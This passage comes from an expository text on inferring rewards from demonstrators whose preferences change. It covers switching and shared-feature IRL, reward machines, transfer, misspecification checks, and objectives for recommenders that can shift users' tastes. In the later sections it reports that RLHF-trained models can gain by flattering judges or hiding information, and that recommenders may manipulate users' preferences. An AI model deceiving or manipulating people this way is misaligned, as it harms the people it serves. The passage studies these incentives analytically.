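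Going back as far as possible each time never costs an extra switch, because a reward that explains a stretch also explains every shorter stretch inside it. The state values kept in the second step do no harm either. If they differ by $d(s)$ from the values that some constant reward would need, the observer can add $d(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,d(s')$ to that reward at every step, and it will explain the same behaviour. (The published proof adjusts only the last step of the stretch, which would make the reward change within it. Adjusting every step by the same amount repairs the argument.)

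With 10 states and 4 actions, it takes 60 numbers to describe two steps of behaviour, but one reward function has only 40. Fitting arbitrary behaviour would therefore normally require the reward to switch at every step, so finding only a few switches in a long record is evidence that the regimes are real.

The method assumes that the demonstrator foresees every switch, whereas the switching models in the previous section assume that it foresees none. If a switch surprises the demonstrator, the algorithm will usually still find the right switching time but get the earlier reward wrong. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the switch leaves the café worth 2 less than the walker had expected. The observer will infer that, before the switch, the reward for each step in the café was 2 lower than it really was, and the reward for each action leading there was 1.8 higher.

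In practice the observer has only estimates of the policies, and even small errors would make the exact equations impossible to solve. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay therefore let each log-probability differ from its estimate by up to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\hat\pi-\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\delta}},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability, $n$ is the number of visits to that state at that step, and $\delta$ is the confidence level. They set $\delta$ to 0.9999. For an action with an estimated probability of 20 per cent, the tolerance is 0.14 after 8,000 visits and 0.02 after 320,000. After 100 visits, $\epsilon$ is larger than the probability itself and the formula gives no usable bound.

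The guarantee they prove covers less than this procedure needs. It requires a known lower bound on the true probability, but they use the estimate instead. It also covers only one action in one state at one step, and their test grid has 6,250 such combinations (25 cells, 5 actions and 50 steps). Even with a confidence level of 99.99 per cent for each combination, the guarantee allows up to a 62 per cent chance that at least one true value lies outside its range, although the real chance is probably much smaller.

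The algorithm was tested on 10 random reward functions, each with five switches. The adjusted Rand index in the table measures how well the inferred regimes match the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random groupings.

| Trajectories | Switches found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
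| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm found all five switches every time when it had the exact policies. With too little data, it missed some switches but never found too many. It missed them because the tolerance could be larger than the change in reward. With 200,000 trajectories, each cell had about 8,000 visits per step and the tolerance for a typical action was 0.14, but the smallest switches changed each reward by at most 0.1.

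The smallest data set in the table is a thousand times larger than the 200 trips that Ashwood and colleagues had from thirsty mice. An observer with a realistic amount of data would do better to compare total likelihoods, as change-point IRL does, because small discrepancies within the tolerance at every step can still add up to strong evidence over many states and steps.

### A few shared features

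Their second method allows the reward to change at every step but assumes that it always combines the same few features. As in dynamic IRL, each feature is a map of rewards, and neither the maps nor their weights are known. But these maps assign a reward to every action in every state, whereas those in dynamic IRL cover only states. With two maps, the 800 unknowns in the earlier example become 120, because each map has 40 rewards and 20 weights.

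If we put the rewards into a table with one column per step, the number of maps needed is the rank of the table, which is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern in the table. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab, Tercan and Ozay minimise the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

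The substitute doesn't always give the lowest rank. Suppose a table has columns (1, 2) and (2, $x$), and the behaviour determines every entry except $x$. With $x = 4$, the second column is twice the first, so one map is enough, and the singular values are 5 and 0. With $x = 1$, the singular values are 3 and 1, which have a smaller sum, so the method would choose $x = 1$ and report two maps.

In a test with one map for home and one for water, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's method recovered both maps, and they looked cleaner than those from dynamic IRL. But dynamic IRL was too slow to use all the demonstrations, so it had far fewer. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay also aligned the recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them, since different pairs of maps can give the same rewards. An observer who doesn't know the true maps can't do this alignment.

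A better test is whether the inferred rewards predict behaviour in a new environment. The table shows how well rewards inferred in an open grid do this in two other grids, one with walls and one with sticky cells that are hard to leave. Each score is the average log-likelihood of the choices of a demonstrator with the true reward, under the policy that the inferred reward implies in that grid. Higher values are better.

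| Basis of the prediction | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with few features predicted almost as well as the true one. The copied policy came next in the grid with walls, ahead of the other two inferred rewards. It also beat the fixed reward in both grids, even though the fixed-reward method had the true features. So inferring a reward with the wrong structure can be worse than not inferring one. However, the test favoured the new method, because the simulated demonstrator foresaw how its weights would change, and dynamic IRL assumes it can't.

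### Rewards that only look different

An observer who infers rewards for January and February separately may get two very different functions that imply the same behaviour, for instance because one is a shaped version of the other. If the observer compared them number by number, they would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator's reward had changed.

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues met the same difficulty in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* while searching for a single fixed reward. Their method, BO-IRL, looks for the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. Scoring each candidate requires solving a decision problem, so BO-IRL fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. The Gaussian processes in the earlier section correlated the rewards of similar states,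 but this one correlates the scores of similar reward functions. An ordinary kernel does this badly because it treats equivalent rewards as unrelated when their parameters are very different.

Their kernel first describes each candidate by how strongly it favours a demonstrated trajectory $\tau$ over random trajectories $\tau'$ with the same length and starting point:

$$\rho(R)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}},$$

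where $R(\tau)$ is the discounted total reward. If the demonstration has a total of 3 and two random trajectories have totals of 2 and 1, $\rho$ is 0.67. Adding a constant to every reward raises all three totals equally, so $\rho$ stays the same. Shaping changes a total only through the potentials of the first and last states. All the trajectories share the first state, and discounting shrinks the effect of the last one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 21 per cent of it remains after 15 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. With several demonstrations, each candidate becomes a list of these numbers, and candidates with similar lists get similar predicted scores.

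On simulated trips through the road network of Börlange, Sweden, BO-IRL needed an average of 2 candidate rewards to match the demonstrator's performance, compared with 9.5 when it used an ordinary kernel and 98 for Bayesian IRL. The results also showed that many different rewards explained the trips, as long as they traded off travel time against left turns correctly.

Someone studying a changing demonstrator could use the same lists to compare rewards from different months, with the same trajectories for each. This would remove many false differences, but it wouldn't identify the right reward. When Balakrishnan and colleagues used BO-IRL to teach a robot arm to reach a target, the arm's success rate fell late in the search, even though the inferred reward fitted the demonstrations better. The later reward was high anywhere within a large distance of the target, so the arm gained little by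 moving closer.

### Rewards with a memory

A fixed reward can also appear to change because it depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching an office, but only if it has picked up coffee on the way. An observer who considers only its position will infer that the office is worthless until the robot visits the coffee machine and valuable afterwards. SWIRL can make a reward depend on the previous location, but the robot may have picked up the coffee a hundred steps ago.

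A reward machine represents such a memory with a few internal states. Each place has a label, such as "coffee", "office" or "nothing". When the robot arrives somewhere, the machine reads the label, gives a reward and may change its internal state. The coffee task needs three internal states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, and finished. If the observer defines the state as the position together with the internal state, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward.

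In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer the machine from behaviour alone. For each candidate machine, they replay the labels the demonstrator encountered to work out its internal state at every choice, then score the choices with the Boltzmann rule. Their prior favours machines that rarely give rewards or change state. With two possible reward values, for example, each additional rewarded transition in a machine divides its prior probability by three.

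An average of two machines has no clear meaning, so they look for the single most probable one. They use simulated annealing, a search that often accepts worse candidates at first and rarely does so later. The search got stuck when it changed one transition at a time, because improving a machine often takes several changes at once. They therefore change about half the entries in early steps and only one or two in later ones.

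In three small grids, a robot trained on the inferred reward machine did at least as well as the demonstrator. In the coffee task it earned an average of 0.68, compared with the demonstrator's 0.55. In a version with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2, it earned 2.0, compared with 1.37. The robot could do better because it could avoid the demonstrator's random mistakes. But Topper and colleagues gave their method the labels, the possible reward values and the number of internal states, and they tested the robot in the same grid where the demonstrations took place. The results show that the inferred machines led to good behaviour in those grids, but they don't show that the machines had the right structure.

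*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes one of these requirements by inferring reward machines from the demonstrator's states and policy, without the labels. It also shows which trajectories are sufficient for this. The observer can request that particular trajectories be continued, which reduces the total data it needs.

A correct reward machine explains more than a switching model does. If the coffee machine moves to another floor, the observer can use the reward machine to predict that the office will become attractive after the robot has been to that floor. A switching model that recorded only a change at step 12 gives no basis for that prediction.

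### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an observer gains by assuming that one reward applies in several environments. They generated sets of 10 environments that had the same 20 states, 5 actions and reward, but different transition probabilities. In one kind of set, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the other, some were alike and some were very different. After 100 demonstrations, they measured each method's largest loss across 1,000 unseen environments.

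| Observer's method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the policy from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Infer the reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Infer one reward, using all 10 in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infer one reward, choosing the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

An observer who saw only one environment did better by copying the policy than by inferring a reward. Behaviour in one environment leaves parts of the reward undetermined, and the demonstrator's behaviour in new environments may depend on those parts. The second and third methods fit the reward in the same way, so the drop from 18.2 to 3.2 comes from observing behaviour under the same reward in different environments.

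In the last method, the observer requests each demonstration from the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. In a test with 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way were as useful as 100 taken from the mazes in turn. The observer often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where the demonstrator wandered at random. This showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same to the demonstrator. Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the observed environments can reveal, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

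If the demonstrator's reward changes, the observer can combine evidence from different environments only within a regime, a period in which the reward stays the same. Suppose a driver has the same reward from March to June, and a bridge closes in April. Her routes before and after the closure are then evidence about the same reward from two environments. An observer who lets the reward differ every month can't combine this evidence, because any change in her routes could be due to a change in what she wants.

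### Confident, tidy and false

All these benefits depend on assuming the right structure. Suppose a woman with a fixed reward function chooses every day between cycling to work and taking the bus. Cycling is worth 2.20 more to her than the bus on dry days and 2.20 less on wet days, so with $\beta = 1$ she cycles on 90 per cent of dry days and 10 per cent of wet ones. The observer has no record of the weather.

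| | Wet days | Days she cycles | Inferred value of cycling over the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| Winter | 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

With 100 choices from each season, the two estimates are more than five standard errors apart. A model with two regimes fits better than a fixed reward by 17.6 log units, far more than the usual penalties for an extra regime. The observer would conclude that she enjoyed cycling until the autumn and then stopped enjoying it. More data from the same two seasons would only make the observer more certain of this. If the weather had worsened gradually, an observer using a model with a drifting reward would have concluded that her enthusiasm slowly faded.

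If the observer adds the weather to the record, a fixed reward explains the whole year. It needs two numbers, the value of cycling in dry weather and the value in wet weather. That is no more than the two-regime model needs, and the fit is better by another 50 log units.

The mistake affects what the observer predicts and does. In a spring when 30 per cent of days are wet, she will cycle 66 per cent of the time, but an observer who still uses the winter reward will predict 42 per cent. An employer who believes she no longer likes cycling might offer her a bus pass when she would rather have a raincoat. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can lead to behaviour that is arbitrarily bad by the true reward.

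An observer can sometimes tell from the fit that a model is wrong, as when a switching model needs more and more regimes to fit a drifting reward. The cyclist's seasonal averages can't reveal the error, because the two-regime model has two parameters to fit two averages and will always match them. But the model also implies that her choices within a season are independent of one another. If wet days come in spells, her bus days will too, and an observer who looks at the order of her choices will find a pattern that neither regime explains.

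## Checking an inferred reward and deciding which one to act on

The two-regime model of the cyclist fitted her seasonal averages perfectly but was wrong about what she wanted. An observer who plans to act on an inferred reward therefore needs tests that a wrong model can fail. The tests below are ordered from least effort to most. The first needs only a computer, and the last requires the demonstrator to act somewhere new.

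### Recovering known rewards

The observer starts by inventing some rewards, simulating demonstrators that act on them and running the whole method on the simulated records. Some of these demonstrators should break the method's assumptions. The set should include at least one demonstrator that is stationary, one that learns, one whose reward drifts and one whose reward switches, each with about as many choices as the real record. The method fails if it finds change in the stationary demonstrator, or if the true rewards lie outside its 90 per cent credible intervals much more often than one time in ten.

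In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much worse reward inference becomes when the observer assumes the wrong kind of demonstrator. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, each of which alters one part of the formula for an action's value. For example, a myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, and an optimistic one overestimates the chance of good outcomes. In one set of random problems, the observer had 64 candidate rewards, and its score was minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, so lower scores are better. An observer that ignores the behaviour gives every candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16. One that becomes confident in a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of only 0.1 per cent scores 6.9.

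Observers who treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than observers who ignored the behaviour. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, a myopic demonstrator goes to the small reward because the other is beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Giles and Chan found a similar result for learning rules.

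A demonstrator's bias could make its reward easier to infer, provided the observer modelled the bias correctly. In a driving simulator with four candidate rewards, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all of them, so watching it reduced the observer's uncertainty by only 0.004 out of a possible 1.39. A car that planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed, so watching it reduced the uncertainty by 0.70.

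*IR$^3$* (2026) uses the same kind of check for language models. It reconstructs a reward from the difference between a model's behaviour before and after training, and compares the result with five reward models that the experimenters already know.

Passing this check shows only that the method works for the kinds of demonstrator the observer thought to simulate. All of Chan and colleagues' demonstrators had fixed policies, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the earlier work they cite on modelling imperfect people also assumes fixed policies. A person may be both biased and learning, and a method that works for biased demonstrators and for learning ones may still fail when the two are combined.

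### Predicting later choices

Next, the observer fits the model to the early part of the real record and predicts the rest. This is a much harder test than predicting steps held out at random.

Suppose β is 1 and a listener's reward gap in favour of jazz was 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in four successive months. Three models fit these months well and could all fill in a few missing days, but they disagree about month eight:

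| Model | Predicted gap | Predicted share of jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Learner who halves the remaining distance to 2 each month | 1.98 | 88% |
| Random walk | 1.75 | 85% |
| Squared exponential kernel, lengthscale one month, mean zero | 0.00 | 50% |

If she chooses jazz 88 per cent of the time in month eight, a few dozen choices will rule out the third model. But each choice favours the first model over the second by only 0.003 log units on average, so even a thousand choices give only weak evidence that she is a learner. A model that fails this test usually makes predictions that get worse further into the future, or that are no better than repeating the latest month's shares.

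Perfect predictions would not prove that the reward is correct, because an observer can find a reward to fit almost any policy, even that of a demonstrator with no goals. Suppose a man who wants fruit picks cake 73 per cent of the time out of habit. The observer infers that cake is worth 1 more to him than fruit, and predicts exactly how often he will pick each for as long as the habit lasts. The predictions test the reward and the behavioural model together, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

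The demonstrator's beliefs about its environment create a similar ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might still take when conditions change, if an observer can only partly infer the agent's internal model of the world.

### Simulating the record again

The observer can also repeatedly draw a reward from the posterior and simulate a complete record from it. If the model is adequate, the real record should look like a typical simulated one, including in features that were not used to fit the model.

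The observer can count how often the cyclist makes the same choice two days running. In 100-day winters simulated from the two-regime model, about 51 of the 99 consecutive pairs will match, give or take 5. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next 90 per cent of the time, about 75 pairs in her real record will match. The difference shows that the model is missing something, and the long spells of the same choice suggest it may be something that persists from day to day, such as the weather.

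This check can detect only the discrepancies the observer chooses to measure. It also cannot distinguish a learner from an expert with a changing reward if both explanations give every choice the same probability.

### Varying the assumptions

A conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the settings. The observer should refit the model with different values of β, different priors on how fast the reward changes, and one more or one fewer regime. If the estimated date of the main change moves by months or a weight changes sign, the conclusion depended on the setting. In the earlier three-week example, the estimated weight rose at every step variance, but its final value ranged from 0.21 to 0.92, so the observer could report that the weight rose but not by how much.

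With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the reward, but with limited data it also changes the influence of the prior. In the earlier example of a demonstrator who picked A over B in 9 of 10 choices, the most probable reward gap is 1.24 with β = 1, which predicts A 78 per cent of the time. With β = 5 and the same prior, the gap is 0.42, which predicts A 89 per cent of the time. A smaller β requires a larger reward gap to explain the same choices, and the prior makes large gaps less probable.

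A conclusion that holds under all of these checks may still be wrong if every version of the model makes the same mistake. The cyclist's record, for example, did not include the weather, and changing β or the number of regimes would not have added it.

### How wrong the behavioural model can be

Nobody can try every possible mistake, so Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones are harmless in principle. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. An inferred reward can then meet either of two standards, which are having the same optimal policies as the true reward and ranking all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

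| Observer assumes | Optimal policies are right if | Full ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | The assumption is exactly true, and the demonstrator uses every optimal action | No guarantee, even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann rationality | The demonstrator tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often | At most β is wrong |
| Optimality with a bonus for random choice | No simple condition | At most the size of the bonus is wrong |

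The Boltzmann assumption is the most forgiving. That is why pooling the choices of the learner that went from 50/50 to 90/10 gave the right favourite, though the wrong reward gap: A was still its most frequent action overall. A learner that held a mistaken favourite for most of the record would not meet that condition.

These guarantees also require the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that small errors in either can have large effects, contrary to what they expected in their first analysis. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are exact opposites after shaping and scale are removed. For the usual behavioural models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount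 factor or the transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

Suppose a walker has no feelings about the café from the first section, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. With a potential of 1,000 at the café, the shaped reward is 900 for entering and −1,000 for leaving a step later. The discounted amounts cancel, so this reward fits her behaviour as well as a reward of zero does. If her discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 910, and the same reward implies that she loses 10 on every visit and should stay away. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough potential creates an error like this.

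Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. With β = 1, a demonstrator whose reward for A is 0.01 higher than for B chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time. Reversing the gap gives the exact opposite reward but lowers that share only to 49.75 per cent. The observer would need about 160,000 choices for either share to differ from a half by two standard errors.

These are worst cases. A demonstrator with a gap of 0.01 hardly cares which option it gets, and Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of the preference. A prior that rules out huge potentials would also exclude the strange café reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is not excluded. Their theorems are a good reason to include the discount factor among the settings to vary, but we can't tell from them how large the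 error will be in a typical problem.

Villin and colleagues reach a more encouraging result for a demonstrator that acts on a slightly wrong version of the true reward. If that version is the same in every environment, the inferred reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator itself performs, apart from the usual estimation error. This result covers a person who has slightly misunderstood the task, but not the myopic demonstrator, whose behaviour may match one reward in a small grid and a very different one in a large grid. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover much the same kind of mistake. When their distance defines an acceptable error, the Boltzmann model is robust only to demonstrators that are Boltzmann-rational for a nearby reward, up to shaping and scale.

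### Testing the reward somewhere new

The most demanding check is to predict what the demonstrator will do after the environment's transition probabilities change, as when a bridge closes. Changing only the starting point is not enough. If two rewards rank policies identically from one starting point, they do so from any other, so in theory a wrong reward that passed before will pass again. Skalse and Abate prove that under the standard behavioural models, no reward inferred in one environment is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies after the transition probabilities change, even if the behavioural model is correct.

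An inferred reward fails the check if it predicts behaviour in a new environment less well than a copy of the old policy does, as dynamic IRL's reward did in Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's grid with walls. If it passes, the observer has evidence only about the aspects of the reward that the new environment reveals. Using several environments is better. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that transfer is guaranteed when the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the observer can't identify the reward completely.

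The test is hard to time when the demonstrator is changing. If the observer tests a driver on the day she moves to a new city, her mistakes may reflect ignorance of the roads, but if it waits until she knows them, her reward may have changed. One solution is to change something whose effect she can see at once, such as closing a road on her usual route and putting up a sign.

### The target when the demonstrator was learning

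Even if the reward passes these tests, the observer still has to decide whether to act on what the demonstrator wanted earlier, wants now or will want later.

If the demonstrator was learning, the natural reward to act on is its true reward or, if the observer can't estimate that, its latest belief about that reward. The listener who skipped jazz in January was mistaken about her own taste, so a recommender has no reason to keep avoiding jazz. Her latest belief may still be wrong about music she gave up on early. If her latest choices in a genre don't match the estimated true reward, the recommender can play her one song from it and see whether she skips it.

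In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues also think it would be strange to call a change of belief a change of reward. They suggest that a system could score outcomes by how the person would judge them if her beliefs were correct. If it used her actual beliefs instead, it could raise its score by deceiving her.

### Choosing between past, present and future rewards

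If the reward itself changed, no later version corrects an earlier one. Carroll and colleagues study an assistant whose actions can also cause the change. They extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward weights $w$ change along with the state,

$$P(s_{t+1}, w_{t+1} \mid s_t, w_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is now the assistant's action. Any $w$ can score any action, including an action taken while the person had a different reward. A person who now loves conspiracy theories can be asked whether the assistant should have shown them to her a year ago. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward the person could come to have.

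Expanding the state to include the cause of a change helps with inference but doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the state includes the person's current taste, the obvious single reward scores each moment by her taste at that moment, which is only one of several choices.

For example, consider a recommender that serves one listener for ten weeks. Each week it plays her genre A or genre B, or leaves her alone, which is worth 0. The other values depend on her taste:

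| | Plays A | Plays B |
|---|---|---|
| While she prefers A | 2 | −1 |
| While she prefers B | −1 | 3 |

She starts out preferring A. Left alone, she would come to prefer B in week 7 and never change back. If the recommender plays B before then, she switches the week after it does. The recommender is partly responsible for the change because it can make her switch sooner.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table's third column gives the best plan from week 1 under each. The last column gives the best plan for the remaining weeks, assuming the recommender has already played B in week 1 and she therefore prefers B by week 2. Week 1 is still the starting point in that column.

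| Objective | Taste that scores each week | Best plan from week 1 | Best plan after early change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste that week | B throughout | B |
| Final reward | Her taste at the end | B throughout | B |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | A throughout | A |
| Natural shifts | The taste she would have had if left alone | A for six weeks, then B | A until week 6, then B |
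| Constrained real-time | Her taste that week, with no influence allowed | A for six weeks, then B | None satisfies the constraint |
| Myopic | Her taste that week, ignoring later weeks | A for six weeks, then B | B |
| Privileged | One taste that the designer considers correct | A or B throughout | A or B |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have must prefer the plan to being left alone | A mixture, such as A for six weeks, then B | A in four to seven weeks, B in the rest |

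### Objections to each objective

Real-time reward can favour changing the listener, even though it sounds reasonable to judge each week by her preferences at the time. Over the five weeks of the example, the recommender earns 26 by playing B throughout and 24 by waiting until she changes by herself, so it does better by annoying her for one week to make her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in problems with two rewards and an irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the best average reward after it is higher than the best without it. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly optimise real-time reward.

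Final reward gives even more freedom to influence her, because her original taste doesn't affect the score. Playing B throughout scores 30, including 3 for the first week, which she disliked at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it. A model trained this way can gain by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

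Under initial reward, the recommender keeps playing A after she has come to dislike it. By her taste at the time, the ten weeks are worth 8 to her instead of 24. Serving the initial reward does not always prevent influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial reward pushes him to become a poet and to remain one.

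The natural-shifts objective avoids freezing her taste, but it doesn't let the assistant help her develop better than she would have alone. It would also make the poet miserable. The constrained version rules out all influence, including the kind people want from a teacher or therapist. Under this version, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

A myopic recommender never accepts a worse week now in exchange for better weeks later, so it has no incentive to bring her change forward. It can still influence people by accident. Clickbait gets more attention today but makes readers distrust the site later, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A shorter horizon therefore prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others.

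A privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right one, but that requires judging which of her tastes is better. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to avoid this judgement. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the plan must score at least as high as leaving her alone under every reward she could have. Among such plans, the system picks one that can't be improved under one reward without making it worse under another. Here, any plan with A in four to seven weeks and B in the others qualifies. The order makes no difference, because the reward for each taste is summed over all ten weeks, so the recommender may still play B first and change her taste early. If the tastes disagreed more strongly, with −3 for the wrong genre under either, only leaving her alone would qualify.

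Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. They also argue that no general formula could choose correctly from the rewards and their dynamics alone. They give two examples, one in which an assistant can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist and another in which it can nudge a tired woman to exercise. Both people oppose the influence beforehand and welcome it afterwards. The numbers in the two problems are identical, but most people would approve of the influence only in the second.

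This argument works only if the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the person would be deceived. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice.

### What the recommender would need to know

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward and how each one changes. An observer using IRL has to estimate both, and the recommender's behaviour makes this harder. Suppose four out of five songs it offers are from genre B and the listener picks among them at random. She will choose B 80 per cent of the time, and an observer who ignores what was on offer will infer that B's reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. To avoid this error, the observer has to calculate the likelihood of each choice relative to the songs she could have chosen.

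Three of the objectives (natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD) also require knowing what would have happened if the recommender had left her alone. Her record can't show this, because she was never left alone. The recommender could leave some randomly chosen listeners alone for a while and compare their choices with those of similar listeners. This would show the average effect on people like her, but not whether she would have changed in week 7. Carroll and colleagues' proposal for learning how rewards change also combines data from different people. It assumes that people in the same state of mind share a reward and change in the same way.

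The date from which the recommender measures influence matters as much as the objective. Suppose it estimates her reward afresh in week 2, after changing her taste, and measures influence from then. She now prefers B and would continue to if left alone, so every objective favours B unless the designer has privileged a taste for A. Regular retraining can therefore hide past influence by making it part of the baseline. To prevent this, the recommender has to keep its earlier estimates of her reward and a record of what it showed her.

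### Preferences that form through interaction

All eight objectives assume that the listener has a definite reward at any moment, even if it later changes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often form preferences as they act. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. Measuring a preference can also change it. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.

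If this is right, the listener may have had no settled view of genre B before the recommender played it, so there may have been no earlier reward for the observer to find, though IRL would still return one. A gap near zero could mean either that she knew both genres and liked them equally or that she had not yet formed a taste.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it affects the way a person's preferences develop, instead of by how well it satisfies them at any one time. Changes should be coherent, based on accurate information and free from manipulation. The person should endorse them on reflection and keep the power to direct her own life. On this view, playing B early might be acceptable if the recommender labelled B as something new and made it easy to return to A. Playing the same songs while hiding A would not be acceptable, even if she ended up with the same taste.

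These criteria take account of how the change came about, which Carroll and colleagues' two identical examples leave out. But they are harder to measure than a reward, and endorsement still depends on when the recommender asks her. She will answer as someone who prefers A before the change and as someone who prefers B afterwards. Asking at both times at least separates the changes she welcomes in advance from those she accepts only once they have happened.
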